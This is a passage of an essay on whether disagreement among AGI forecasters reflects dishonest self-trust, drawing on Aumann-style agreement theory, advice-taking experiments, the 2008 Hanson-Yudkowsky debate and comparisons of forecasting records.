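Economists also disagree about whether interest rates should rise at all. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) found that expecting transformative AI should raise rates substantially before it arrives, if richer households will control more of the automated labour. Maresca's later model allows households to differ more, and according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe assets falls to near zero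 even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. If AI enriches mainly people who own shares, those who hold safe bonds may save more because they expect to be poorer.

Evidence from bond markets doesn't clearly support the original rule either. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI forecasts earlier. Under the original rule, these falls would mean that good news about AI made investors expect less growth or a lower risk of extinction, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, in which yields fall even though investors expect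 more growth, for example because AI profits go to rich households that save a lot, or because AI improves the government's finances.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, confirmed the fall in yields but found that they rose by about 0.1 points around the median release of a model whose weights anyone can download. With both kinds of release included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Bond prices may well respond to news about AI, but nobody yet knows how to use that response to estimate when AGI will arrive.

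Milgrom and Stokey proved that when traders agree on how to interpret evidence, a trader who has seen prices change learns nothing more from their own private information. If bond markets priced AGI in this way, Kokotajlo and Erdil should both adopt the market's probability, whatever each has heard from people at AI companies.

A comment on Chow and colleagues' companion post, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, gives a reason to doubt that bond markets forecast AI timelines. A trader who finds out that a share is underpriced can profit from it. But someone who learns that the chance of doom is 10% and not 1% can do little except spend more, so no investment firm will pay an analyst to study the question. Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet that real rates will rise, and they estimate that traders could make at least $1 trillion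 from such an error in American government bonds alone. That bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while money still matters and rates then rise as the simple rule predicts.

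## Is lasting disagreement dishonest?

Two people who still differ after hearing each other out may have different priors. Cowen and Hanson accept this, but they argue that most disagreements rest on priors of a kind that people condemn in each other, and so they call typical disagreements dishonest. They mean that these disagreements exist mainly because the people in them break standards of rationality that they profess and expect others to meet. They don't mean that people lie, since most people believe what they say in an argument.

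With this definition, Cowen and Hanson do not need to settle whether rational people must share a prior. They only need to establish which priors people regard as rational, and they look for the answer in everyday criticism.

### The argument in steps

1. Honest truth-seekers who share a prior can't knowingly disagree, even if they have small doubts about each other and can't do every calculation.
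2. People knowingly disagree all the time, and in a predictable direction.
3. Lying doesn't explain this, because people mostly believe what they say. Ignorance of the theory doesn't explain it either, because people who have learned the theory go on disagreeing, even with one another. Different priors are the remaining explanation.
4. Genes can't supply a separate prior for every topic, because people can form detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA. But genes could supply one general belief, that one is better than other people at reasoning and resisting bias. Someone with that belief will tend to keep whatever opinion their mood, or the way they first heard of a subject, happened to give them.
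5. People disapprove of such beliefs when they notice them in others.
6. Most lasting disagreement therefore comes from breaking a standard that people uphold, which makes it dishonest.

The opening claim applies to biased people as well as ideal ones. Cowen and Hanson compare a person to a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive. The executive treats the employees' reports as data and tries to correct for their biases, so the company won't knowingly disagree in its official statements with another company run the same way. Anyone who can suspect bias in their own first impressions is in the executive's position. Lederman pointed out that the claim also assumes each person knows the other shares the prior.

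### John, Mary and who "I" am

John and Mary are at neighbouring windows when a car passes. John's first impression is that the car is six years old, and Mary's is that it is three. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is short-sighted, both should give her impression more weight. If they give it two-thirds of the weight, both arrive at four years. If they have no idea whose eyes are better, they should weight the impressions equally, and both arrive at four and a half.

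Now suppose that John and Mary each have a self-favouring prior, meaning that each believes, without any evidence, that they are the better observer. Each puts two-thirds of the weight on their own impression, so John says five years and Mary says four. Both know exactly why the other differs, and talking more about the car won't lead them to agree.

John may be quite open-minded about this. He may accept that flattering oneself is a general human habit, and that if he had been Mary he would have trusted Mary's eyes. With invented numbers, his prior looks like this:

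| If the person thinking is | Chance that John is the better observer |
|---|---|
| John | 70% |
| Mary | 30% |

Mary agrees with every figure in the table, because it correctly describes what each of them believes. But the prior violates a rule that Cowen and Hanson call indexical independence. How well John sees depends on his eyes, his experience and perhaps his education, and these are the same whether "I" refers to John or Mary. Given those facts, "I am John" adds no information about who sees better, so the two percentages should be equal. A man with amnesia who remembers only that he is very clever would learn something about John's intelligence by discovering that he is John, but only because he already has evidence about himself, which a prior excludes.

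Cowen and Hanson cite surveys in which people rate themselves implausibly highly. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists who replied expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. Observers complain about such beliefs as they do about a manager who picks himself for the big sales presentation. They usually accept that he sincerely believes he is the best choice, but object that he has too little reason to believe it.

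This is the weakest part of the argument. Cowen and Hanson offer no survey of the standards that people hold, and the complaints don't all support the same one. They observe that people look down on someone who agrees too easily, as lacking the courage of their convictions. If complaints reveal standards, this one reveals a standard that sometimes favours continuing to disagree. Numerous academics also told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or risk paralyzing self-doubt. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people, when they face the issue, accept that they are not seeking only the truth, because self-confidence has other benefits. Salespeople do better if they believe in the product, and scientists may work harder if they are too optimistic about their projects. But academics who say that disagreeing less would feel dishonest or risk self-doubt may equally be rejecting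 the standard that Cowen and Hanson say everyone upholds.

### Counting the meta-rational

Cowen and Hanson call a person meta-rational if they seek the truth honestly, choose their opinions as if they understood the theory of disagreement, and do not have a prior that favours themselves. Two meta-rational people should be able to recognize each other in a long enough conversation, because each one's opinions will move unpredictably in response to the other's. After that, neither would favour their own judgement over the other's without good reason.

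If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational and everyone has C long conversations with random others, there are CN/2 conversations, since each involves two people. Both people are meta-rational in a share f² of these, so the expected number of agreeing pairs is f²CN/2.

| | People (N) | Conversations each (C) | Meta-rational share (f) | Expected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2 billion | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
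| Academia | 2 million | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Cowen and Hanson know of no pairs of people who almost never disagree about matters of fact, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships in which one person simply follows the other. They conclude that meta-rational people must either be a tiny fraction of the population or be unable to recognize each other. They add that people who think they are meta-rational can't all be right, so nobody has much reason to be confident of being meta-rational.

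The formula is correct, but the conclusion drawn from it is too strong. A thousand pairs are 2,000 people among two billion. Someone who knows 300 people well, each of whom has had 100 long conversations, has about one chance in 3,000 of knowing a member of such a pair. Knowing none is therefore expected if one person in 10,000 is meta-rational, and not very surprising if one in 1,000 is. If the share were 1%, the same person should know about two members, and at 2% about five. So knowing none is good evidence against a share of 2% or more, but very little evidence about smaller shares. Cowen and Hanson describe their calculation as crude, and note that there should be more pairs if meta-rational people sought each other out.

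The test is also strict, because it requires two people to have no dishonest disagreements left. A couple who agree on 99.9% of 10,000 questions still disagree on ten. The LessWrong post *Aumann agreement is common* argues that lasting disagreement is the exception, and that people usually agree once they have talked. Someone who asks a stranger the time and believes the answer has fully adopted the stranger's opinion, but nobody remembers this as a resolved disagreement. Cowen and Hanson claim that any two people can quickly find something to dispute, which can be true even if people agree about a great deal.

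### How much weight do people give to others?

Psychologists have measured self-favouring judgement directly. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates a distance as 400 km, hears another person's estimate of 600 km and settles on 460 km has given the advice a weight of 30%. If the two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 50%.

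*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. On average, participants gave advice a weight of 32% when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Nothing else about the participants or the task independently predicted the overall weight.

Studies that describe the adviser neutrally usually present them as another participant. Giving that person's estimate a weight of 37% would be right only if their typical error were about 30% larger than one's own, and the average participant can't be that much more accurate than the other participants. People should give good advisers' estimates a weight well above 50%, yet they gave them less than 50%. Some participants may have suspected that the experimenters had invented the advice, but this suspicion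 should also have reduced the weight given to good advisers, whose advice still counted for much more than a neutral adviser's.

Giving advice somewhat too little weight adds little error, which may be why people don't notice the mistake. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the other person's estimate a weight of 37% makes the typical error only about 3% larger than a weight of 50% does. Ignoring the other person's estimate makes it 41% larger.

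People can respond to advice differently and still move 37% of the way on average. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 such studies and separated people who ignored the advice, adopted it completely or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often, and complete adoption was fairly rare in all of them. If a quarter of people ignored the advice and everyone else moved halfway, the average would be 37.5%.

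*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found the same discounting in three pre-registered experiments. Participants responded much less to information that someone else had discovered than to equally relevant information that they had discovered themselves. This was true when they had to learn the other person's information through discussion, when the experimenter passed it on perfectly, and even when they saw it with their own eyes. Psychologists often explain the discounting by saying that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, which would make it fairly innocent, but that explanation can't apply in these experiments.

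In that last version, nobody's reasoning or honesty was in doubt. The participants had the same evidence but treated it differently depending on who had found it, which is close to a pure violation of indexical independence. This suggests that Cowen and Hanson are only partly right about the cause. People can disagree without believing that they reason better than others if they give more weight to evidence they found themselves.

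People don't always underweight others' evidence, however. *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with married couples. Women gave their husband's information the same weight as their own, while men responded less than half as much to their wife's information as to their own. When paired with strangers, both men and women heavily discounted their partner's information. So a person who underweights a stranger's evidence may give a spouse's full weight. If the habit came from an inborn belief in one's own superiority, it would be harder to switch off.

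### The theorem in the laboratory

None of these studies tests Aumann's theorem itself, which requires a common prior. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) created a common prior by choosing an urn at random in front of 48 students, who worked in groups of six. Each urn had two compartments, each holding three balls of one colour and one of another.

| Urn | First compartment | Second compartment | Group |
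|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly green, one red | Mostly white, one black | 1 |
| B | Mostly red, one green | Mostly black, one white | 1 |
| C | Mostly green, one red | Mostly black, one white | 2 |
| D | Mostly red, one green | Mostly white, one black | 2 |

The students had to judge whether the urn belonged to group 1 or group 2. Each student privately saw one ball from the first compartment, which by itself gave no information about the group. Then everyone saw 14 more draws. In half of the rounds, all 14 came from the second compartment. If most were black, the urn was almost certainly B or C. A student who had privately seen a red ball should then have moved from 50% to about 75% for group 1, and one who had seen a green ball from 50% to about 25%, even though both interpreted the public draws in the same way.

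After each draw, the students bet on the two groups. A winning bet paid ten points and the nth bet on a group cost n points, so a student who thought group 1 was 70% likely did best by buying seven bets on it. At the end, the experimenters revealed how many bets all six students had placed on each group, and everyone bet once more. Since the earlier bets reflected each student's private ball, ideal reasoners would have ended up agreeing.

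Disagreement remained in 9 of the 24 rounds. Students gave their own earlier bets more than twice as much weight as other people's, even though the majority of bets favoured the right group in 21 of 24 cases. Andreoni and Mylovanov cite a meta-analysis by the economist Georg Weizsäcker that also found a ratio of about two to one, in a different kind of game.

Most of the trouble came from the roughly 20% of students who had favoured one group after seeing only their private ball, when they had no reason to prefer either. These students later gave their own bets more than ten times as much weight as others' bets. The other students gave their own bets about 50% more weight, a difference small enough to be chance. The extra weight may even have been sensible, since one student in five was betting erratically and nobody could tell which ones. Only 16 of the 144 final bets went against the majority.

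Disagreement faded when the public draws came from both compartments, so that students could see the missing evidence. They failed to agree only when they had to infer what other people knew from what those people did. Andreoni and Mylovanov attribute this to excessive doubt about other people's reasoning. Different priors about the urn can't explain it, because they had given everyone the same one. The students therefore made an error that Cowen and Hanson's third step overlooks, in which people share a prior about the world but don't trust each other to reason from it.

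Some of the difficulty may lie in inferring what other people know from their decisions. *Individual vs. Social Learning* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2020) reports an experiment in which pairs of people received private signals and watched each other's past decisions. The median participant extracted only 1.6% of the information in the partner's decisions, and watching the partner didn't make anyone's judgements more accurate. When only one person watched the other, the figure was about 20%. When both watched, each partner's decisions were partly a response to the other's earlier ones, and participants failed to allow for this. A simple preference for one's own judgement would not explain why they did so much worse when both watched.

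People can make better use of others' opinions when those opinions are presented simply. In *Learning from Aggregated Opinion* (2024), Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths told participants how many people held a view and measured how much the participants changed their own views. A Bayesian model predicted the changes better overall than two simpler rules, although one of those rules fitted a substantial share of individuals better. According to *A Comment on “Learning from Aggregated Opinion”*, the results reproduce almost perfectly.

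The experiments therefore confirm that people favour their own judgement without good reason, often by a factor of about two. They don't show that this causes most lasting disagreement. Two people who each move 37% of the way towards the other close about three-quarters of the gap at the first exchange. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, eight weeks of discussion closed only a fifth of the gap between the medians. Either people discount others' opinions much more heavily on subjects they care about than on the distance between two cities, or something besides discounting keeps them from agreeing.

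### Yudkowsky and the modesty argument

LessWrong's *Modesty argument* describes a rule that many readers have taken from Aumann's theorem. Under this rule, two rational people who have common knowledge that they disagree about a simple fact should each move towards the other until they agree. Yudkowsky argued against it in an essay of the same name, which *[SEQ RERUN] The Modesty Argument* dates to 10 December 2006. In one example, he saw a creationist's continued disagreement as no reason to raise his own probability of creationism, even though the creationist could say the same about him.

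Yudkowsky also argued that ideal reasoners do not aim at agreement. Each tries only to find the probability that best fits everything they know, including what the other has said, and agreement follows as a by-product. Moving towards the other person's view copies this result without the reasoning that produces it. He later tried to state the general principle behind modesty, which is that people who think they reason well should ignore their particular grounds for thinking so and expect to be about as reliable as everyone else who thinks the same of themselves. He objected that if people spend a third of their time asleep, and dreamers usually believe they are awake, anyone who considered only their belief that they are awake would have to assign a 33% chance to dreaming.

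The principle fails in the dream example because it requires people to throw away evidence. Cowen and Hanson instead let John and Mary use everything they know about eyesight, training and past accuracy, as long as they would draw the same conclusion from it if they changed places. Cowen and Hanson also suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as strong emotion, a stake in the outcome or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, and disagreeing only with people who show more of these signs than you do. They warn that self-deceivers will pick whichever signs favour them.

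Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that the creationist case is clear, but that people feel they are in a clear case far too often for the feeling to be a good guide. He also said that critics of disagreement need not explain how to resolve it. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance and its opposite 90% has made a mistake, and others can point this out without knowing the right figures. Rescaling to 25% and 75% is an obvious fix, though it may not be the best one. In the same spirit, Hanson recommends a middle position between two people who disagree.

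Yudkowsky's practice is closer to Hanson's than his essay suggests. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs for discussion groups, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to find volunteers and improvise. She understood his reasons and still disagreed, but he trusted his own judgement over hers. The lesson failed badly. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and that he should avoid disagreements with her that they both knew about. He has treated Nick Bostrom similarly. Yudkowsky therefore accepts Cowen and Hanson's conclusion for people whose judgement has earned it, but thinks there are few of them. He and Hanson mostly disagree about who has to show that the other person is a peer.

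### Can the better judge hold firm?

Someone may reasonably discount a judgement that they expect to be bad. The philosopher Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* gives the example of Bob, who expects to be drunk by midnight and to feel sure then that he can drive perfectly. Bob need not adopt that opinion now. By the same reasoning, an expert need not give a novice's opinion the same weight as their own.

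Bayes' rule gives the size of the allowance. Suppose Mary gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and John 70%, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. They disagree with Mary right 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3) and with John right 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7), so when they disagree, Mary is right 79% of the time (27/34). She can keep her answer, but with less than the 90% confidence she had before hearing John's. If both are right 80% of the time, they disagree with Mary right 16% of the time and with John right 16% of the time, so neither has any reason to prefer their own answer. Mary can't then treat the disagreement itself as a sign that John is the worse judge, because he could conclude the same about her.

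Mary, the better judge, may therefore barely change her estimate, but John should also put 79% on her answer, and then they agree. If each puts 79% on their own answer, they disagree about who is more reliable. That is also a question of fact, and Cowen and Hanson argue that a lasting dispute about it is as hard to justify as one about the car. A comment on the forum post *Ingroup deference* raises the same problem for groups that trust their own members because of a good track record. Outsiders can see the record too, so the group has to explain why it draws a stronger conclusion from it than they do.

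Mary could have a good reason to keep disagreeing with John for a while if she knows things about her record that she can't easily prove to him. But she has to be able to say what those things are. The experiments give her reason to doubt herself, because people who have seen all the evidence still favour the part they found themselves.

### Does criticizing bias commit anyone to a common prior?

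A person can object to a judge trying his own son and still believe that rational people may start from different priors. The objection is that this judge's belief in his son's innocence has an unreliable cause, which doesn't imply that every difference in priors is a fault.

Cowen and Hanson can accept this, because they claim that people disapprove of priors that favour whoever holds them, not that people uphold a common prior. They also allow for honest disagreements that come from other kinds of inherited attitudes. Suppose that Ana is by temperament more inclined than Ben to expect rapid technological change, and that neither thinks the other reasons worse. *Are Disagreements Honest?* gives no reason to call them dishonest. Hanson's separate argument about pre-priors does require Ana and Ben to explain why their temperaments should track the truth, but that argument concerns whether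 their priors are rational, and most people have never endorsed any standard on that question.

It is also not dishonest for Ana to expect Ben to move toward her view. In the earlier example, she put AGI by 2035 at 50%, he put it at 10%, and the first report would have moved him to 36%. If that report has a 50% chance of appearing when AGI is coming by then and a 10% chance when it is not, its absence would move him to 6%. Ana gives the report a 30% chance of appearing, so she expects his probability to rise to about 15% on average. By the same calculation, Ben expects hers to fall to about 42%. In *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025), participants with different priors expected new evidence to bring others closer to their own starting point, though they adjusted too little for the quality of the evidence. Those who shared a prior expected no systematic shift in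 either direction, as they should in theory.

The accusation of dishonesty in *Are Disagreements Honest?* is therefore narrower than the title suggests. It applies to someone who would object to a rival's unsupported confidence but who, with no better support, keeps disagreeing with people who seem equally able. It does not apply to everyone whose prior differs, or to anyone who can point to a better record or better evidence than the other side has.

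## Do AGI forecasters trust their own judgement too much?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky are a good test case for the charge of dishonest disagreement, because both knew the theory when they argued online about the future of AI in the last weeks of 2008, and they still did not agree. In May 2001, Hanson had told Yudkowsky that anyone who prefers their own unconscious judgement to someone else's must assume that they are more meta-rational than the other person. Yudkowsky answered that being better informed or a better thinker is enough, and that the two people may agree about which of them that is. Cowen and Hanson later thanked Yudkowsky for his comments on *Are Disagreements Honest?*.

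### Two people who knew the theorem

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains most of the 2008 posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued less about when AGI would arrive than about what would happen next. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself would keep getting better at doing so, and might go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in a week. He said his argument would still hold if this took two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo and Erdil now disagree about much the same thing.

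Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never gained a large lead over other groups. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

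Both men also tried to explain their disagreement, which Hanson attributed to the choice of comparison cases. He counted at most three bursts of mutually improving tools in human history that had substantially raised economic growth. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario needed about sixty doublings of capability, far more than those cases suggest. Yudkowsky added the origins of life and of human minds as comparison cases, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept them.

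Yudkowsky thought Hanson was treating future AIs as black boxes, much like people but cheaper and more numerous. His own work was about what happens when someone changes what is inside the box and builds a bigger or better-designed mind, and he pointed out that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. Hanson had objected that Yudkowsky's abstractions were untested. Yudkowsky doubted that this was Hanson's real reason for disagreeing, because Hanson's own economic model of machine intelligence was about as untested.

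Neither side accepted the other's diagnosis. When Hanson described Yudkowsky's vision as a saga in which a few heroes make a God, Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly". He also corrected the growth estimate, saying he expected an AI to take some years to reach the critical point. Unlike the participants in the adversarial collaboration, Hanson and Yudkowsky still couldn't restate each other's arguments after a month of daily posts, so part of their disagreement was misunderstanding.

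Yudkowsky then wrote a post about the failure, using a fair coin as his example. Ana has evidence that she rates at 4:1 for heads, after allowing for her own bias, so she says 80%. Ben has separate evidence and replies 25% (odds of 1:3). If Ben took her 4:1 at face value, his own evidence must be 1:12, and she should accept his 25%. But Ben may think she is still overrating herself and count her evidence as only 2:1, which makes his own evidence 1:6. If she is sure that her 4:1 was right, she should then say 4:6, or 40%. (Yudkowsky's post has an arithmetic slip here.) Ana and Ben are now 15 points apart only because they disagree about how reliable Ana is.

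That question is hard to settle by argument. Ana knows her own thinking better than Ben does, but she also has more reason to overrate it. Yudkowsky thought once two people trace a dispute back to this point, it "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". He accepted three excuses for continuing to disagree: that the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, that they clearly haven't taken yours into account, or that they clearly trust themselves too much. He added that creationists use all three against scientists, and that anyone whose excuse isn't obvious to onlookers should perhaps not be confident in it.

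Hanson found a gap in this reasoning. If Yudkowsky knew that Hanson would persist only when one of the excuses clearly held, then Hanson's persistence would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, and Yudkowsky should give way. So anyone who uses these excuses must also suppose that the other person doesn't trust them to use the excuses carefully. By Yudkowsky's own standard, his side looks weak, since many careful readers could not see which man was clearly at fault.

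Yudkowsky and Hanson have both since changed their views, but they are not much closer on AI. Yudkowsky has written that deep learning scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He still strongly predicts that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would improve itself explosively, but says he is less sure about lower levels.

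In *On Disagreement, Again*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that rereading Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* led him to an intermediate position on disagreement. For example, his wife, when she is awake and he is half asleep, can confidently disagree with him about whether he was snoring. He now thinks that a person with similar expertise to others may reject a consensus only with specific evidence that the topic badly distorts most people's thinking, as sleep or a strong wish to believe what is socially acceptable does. As a test of self-trust, he suggests asking whether you reliably defer to most people who pass more of your own tests of intelligence, rationality and knowledge than you do. He thinks even the best people give others too little weight.

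### Whom do people say they defer to?

In October 2022, at Kokotajlo's suggestion, two users of the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers there and on LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the 91 replies. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the funder Open Philanthropy, came next, well ahead of the rest. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

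Anyone who has studied a question should give their own reading some weight, so listing yourself is not a sign of arrogance. The survey didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each view. A respondent who put 40% of the weight on their own view and 30% each on Cotra's and Christiano's would have given the same answer as one who put 98% on their own.

The replies may also overstate how many people had a view of their own. One commenter suspected that people wanted to seem to have one, even anonymously, and suggested that the survey really showed whom people claim to defer to. A respondent later admitted that they might have answered "inside view" when they actually had confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from friends. If that was common, some of these people were trusting their community's judgement while thinking it was their own.

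The sample was small, and anyone who saw the announcement could join it. It is also dated, since the replies arrived weeks before the release of ChatGPT. According to Hadshar, Cotra's median for transformative AI moved from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022, so two people could both defer to her and be ten years apart if one used her older estimate. Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's accounts from 2026 show that some leading forecasters still adjust their numbers towards people they respect, but those people mostly belong to the same circle.

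### Has anyone earned the right to hold firm?

A forecaster could reasonably give less weight to others with much worse records. The 2022 tournament allows a first comparison of records, because some of its AI questions had been resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
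|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters, who also had the later AGI dates, were further off on all four results. A general acceleration in AI would produce all four, so they aren't independent. If they were, they would multiply the odds in favor of the experts' way of forecasting AI by about 65. If they count as a single surprise of average size, the factor is a little under 3.

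Even the larger factor would not settle when AGI will arrive. The AI experts gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 20.5%. An observer who trusted both groups equally would have said 33%. Shifting the odds toward the experts by a factor of 3 raises that to about 39%, and trusting them completely raises it only to 46%.

The experts may also have forecast AI better because they tend to expect technology to move fast, which can make their forecasts of other technologies less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the domain experts $3.50. The superforecasters' forecast of the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

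The experts had no such advantage across all 38 resolved questions, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Many of these questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, on which such a rule does well. Still, the result gives little reason to trust anyone's private judgement. The institute also found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. That comparison covered risk rather than AGI dates, and it mixed AI questions with ones about weapons and energy.

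Newer results are consistent with those from the AI questions. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and experts did better but still underestimated progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

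*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped write, forecast well. Events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in its scenario, which many readers found extreme when it appeared. It forecast that the largest company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd expects AGI early and chose which forecasts to compare, so a skeptic might choose others. But he also counted his own forecast as wrong. He joined the institute's expert panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gives a reason to count all these results as only a few separate tests. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, and anyone who had expected it to was right about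 dozens of benchmarks at once.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. In a survey about 2025, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. But the median for OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, was 60% against an actual 72.6%, and the median for Cybench, which tests hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

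Forecasts of things other than benchmark scores have erred less consistently. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. These results support Erdil and Barnett's long-standing argument that benchmark scores run ahead of usefulness, but the revenue figures do not.

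On AI questions that have resolved, groups with shorter timelines have been more accurate. A closer test would compare individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a June 2026 survey wave in which the same people forecast both AGI timelines and the length of tasks that AI systems will soon be able to complete. Once the task-length forecasts resolve, the institute can check whether the panelists who expect AGI soon also forecast task length more accurately.

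Kokotajlo's record gives him some reason to keep his forecast despite disagreeing with Erdil, who underestimated both olympiad results and AI revenue. But Erdil can see the same record, so it supports a lasting difference between their forecasts only if they disagree about how much weight it deserves, and neither has given a number for that.

### Motives

Company leaders gain money and staff when people believe that AGI is close, while public skeptics have readers and reputations that depend on its being far away. Each side uses these incentives as an argument against the other. Many readers accused Todd of believing the hype of AI chief executives in his 2025 article on AGI by 2030, and two chapter titles in Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil describe people as "in denial". Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2008 that people overestimate the likelihood of dramatic stories like his. Yudkowsky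 suspected that dislike of his conclusions contributed to Hanson's resistance, and expected Hanson to suspect something similar of him.

A forecaster's motive to predict early AGI weakens the evidence in the forecast without reversing it. Suppose a listener gives AGI within five years a 30% chance, and a chief executive announces that it is coming by then. If the executive would say so 95% of the time when the company's private evidence is good and 10% of the time when it isn't, the listener should move to 80%. If ambition makes the executive say so 60% of the time when the evidence isn't good, the listener should move only to 40%. The announcement would give the listener no information only if the executive were equally likely to make it whether or not the evidence was good.

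The record shows that company leaders exaggerated only somewhat. According to Todd, assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. Their forecasts were closer than those of the superforecasters, who had no product to sell. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics. The critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, but this doesn't suggest he was insincere, since most AI researchers would have agreed with him. People's motives also don't predict their timelines very well. Erdil works for Google DeepMind and has a median of 2040, while Kokotajlo, who wants the companies slowed down, expects full automation of AI research years earlier.

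Under Hanson's newer rule, a forecaster who wants to discount the other side's view needs specific evidence that the topic has badly distorted that side's thinking. Excitement, fear and denial probably all affect AGI forecasts, but nobody has shown that any of them has impaired Kokotajlo or Erdil nearly as much as sleep impairs Hanson.

### What an honest forecaster could publish

Much of the suspicion that forecasters trust their own judgement too much arises because readers can't see how much weight they give to other people's views. Forecasters could publish that weight. Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast whether AI will be able to do all remote work by 2035, and each publishes four things.

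| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Independent impression | 50% | 10% |
| Weight given to the other | 30% | 30% |
| All-things-considered view | 38% | 22% |
| Reason for the weight | Ben has judged business adoption well but underestimated AI on benchmarks | Ana has judged benchmarks well but expected companies to adopt AI sooner than they did |

The published gap is 16 points, not 40. A third forecaster can also avoid counting Ben twice, as they would by averaging Ben's 10% with Ana's 38%, which already takes Ben's view into account.

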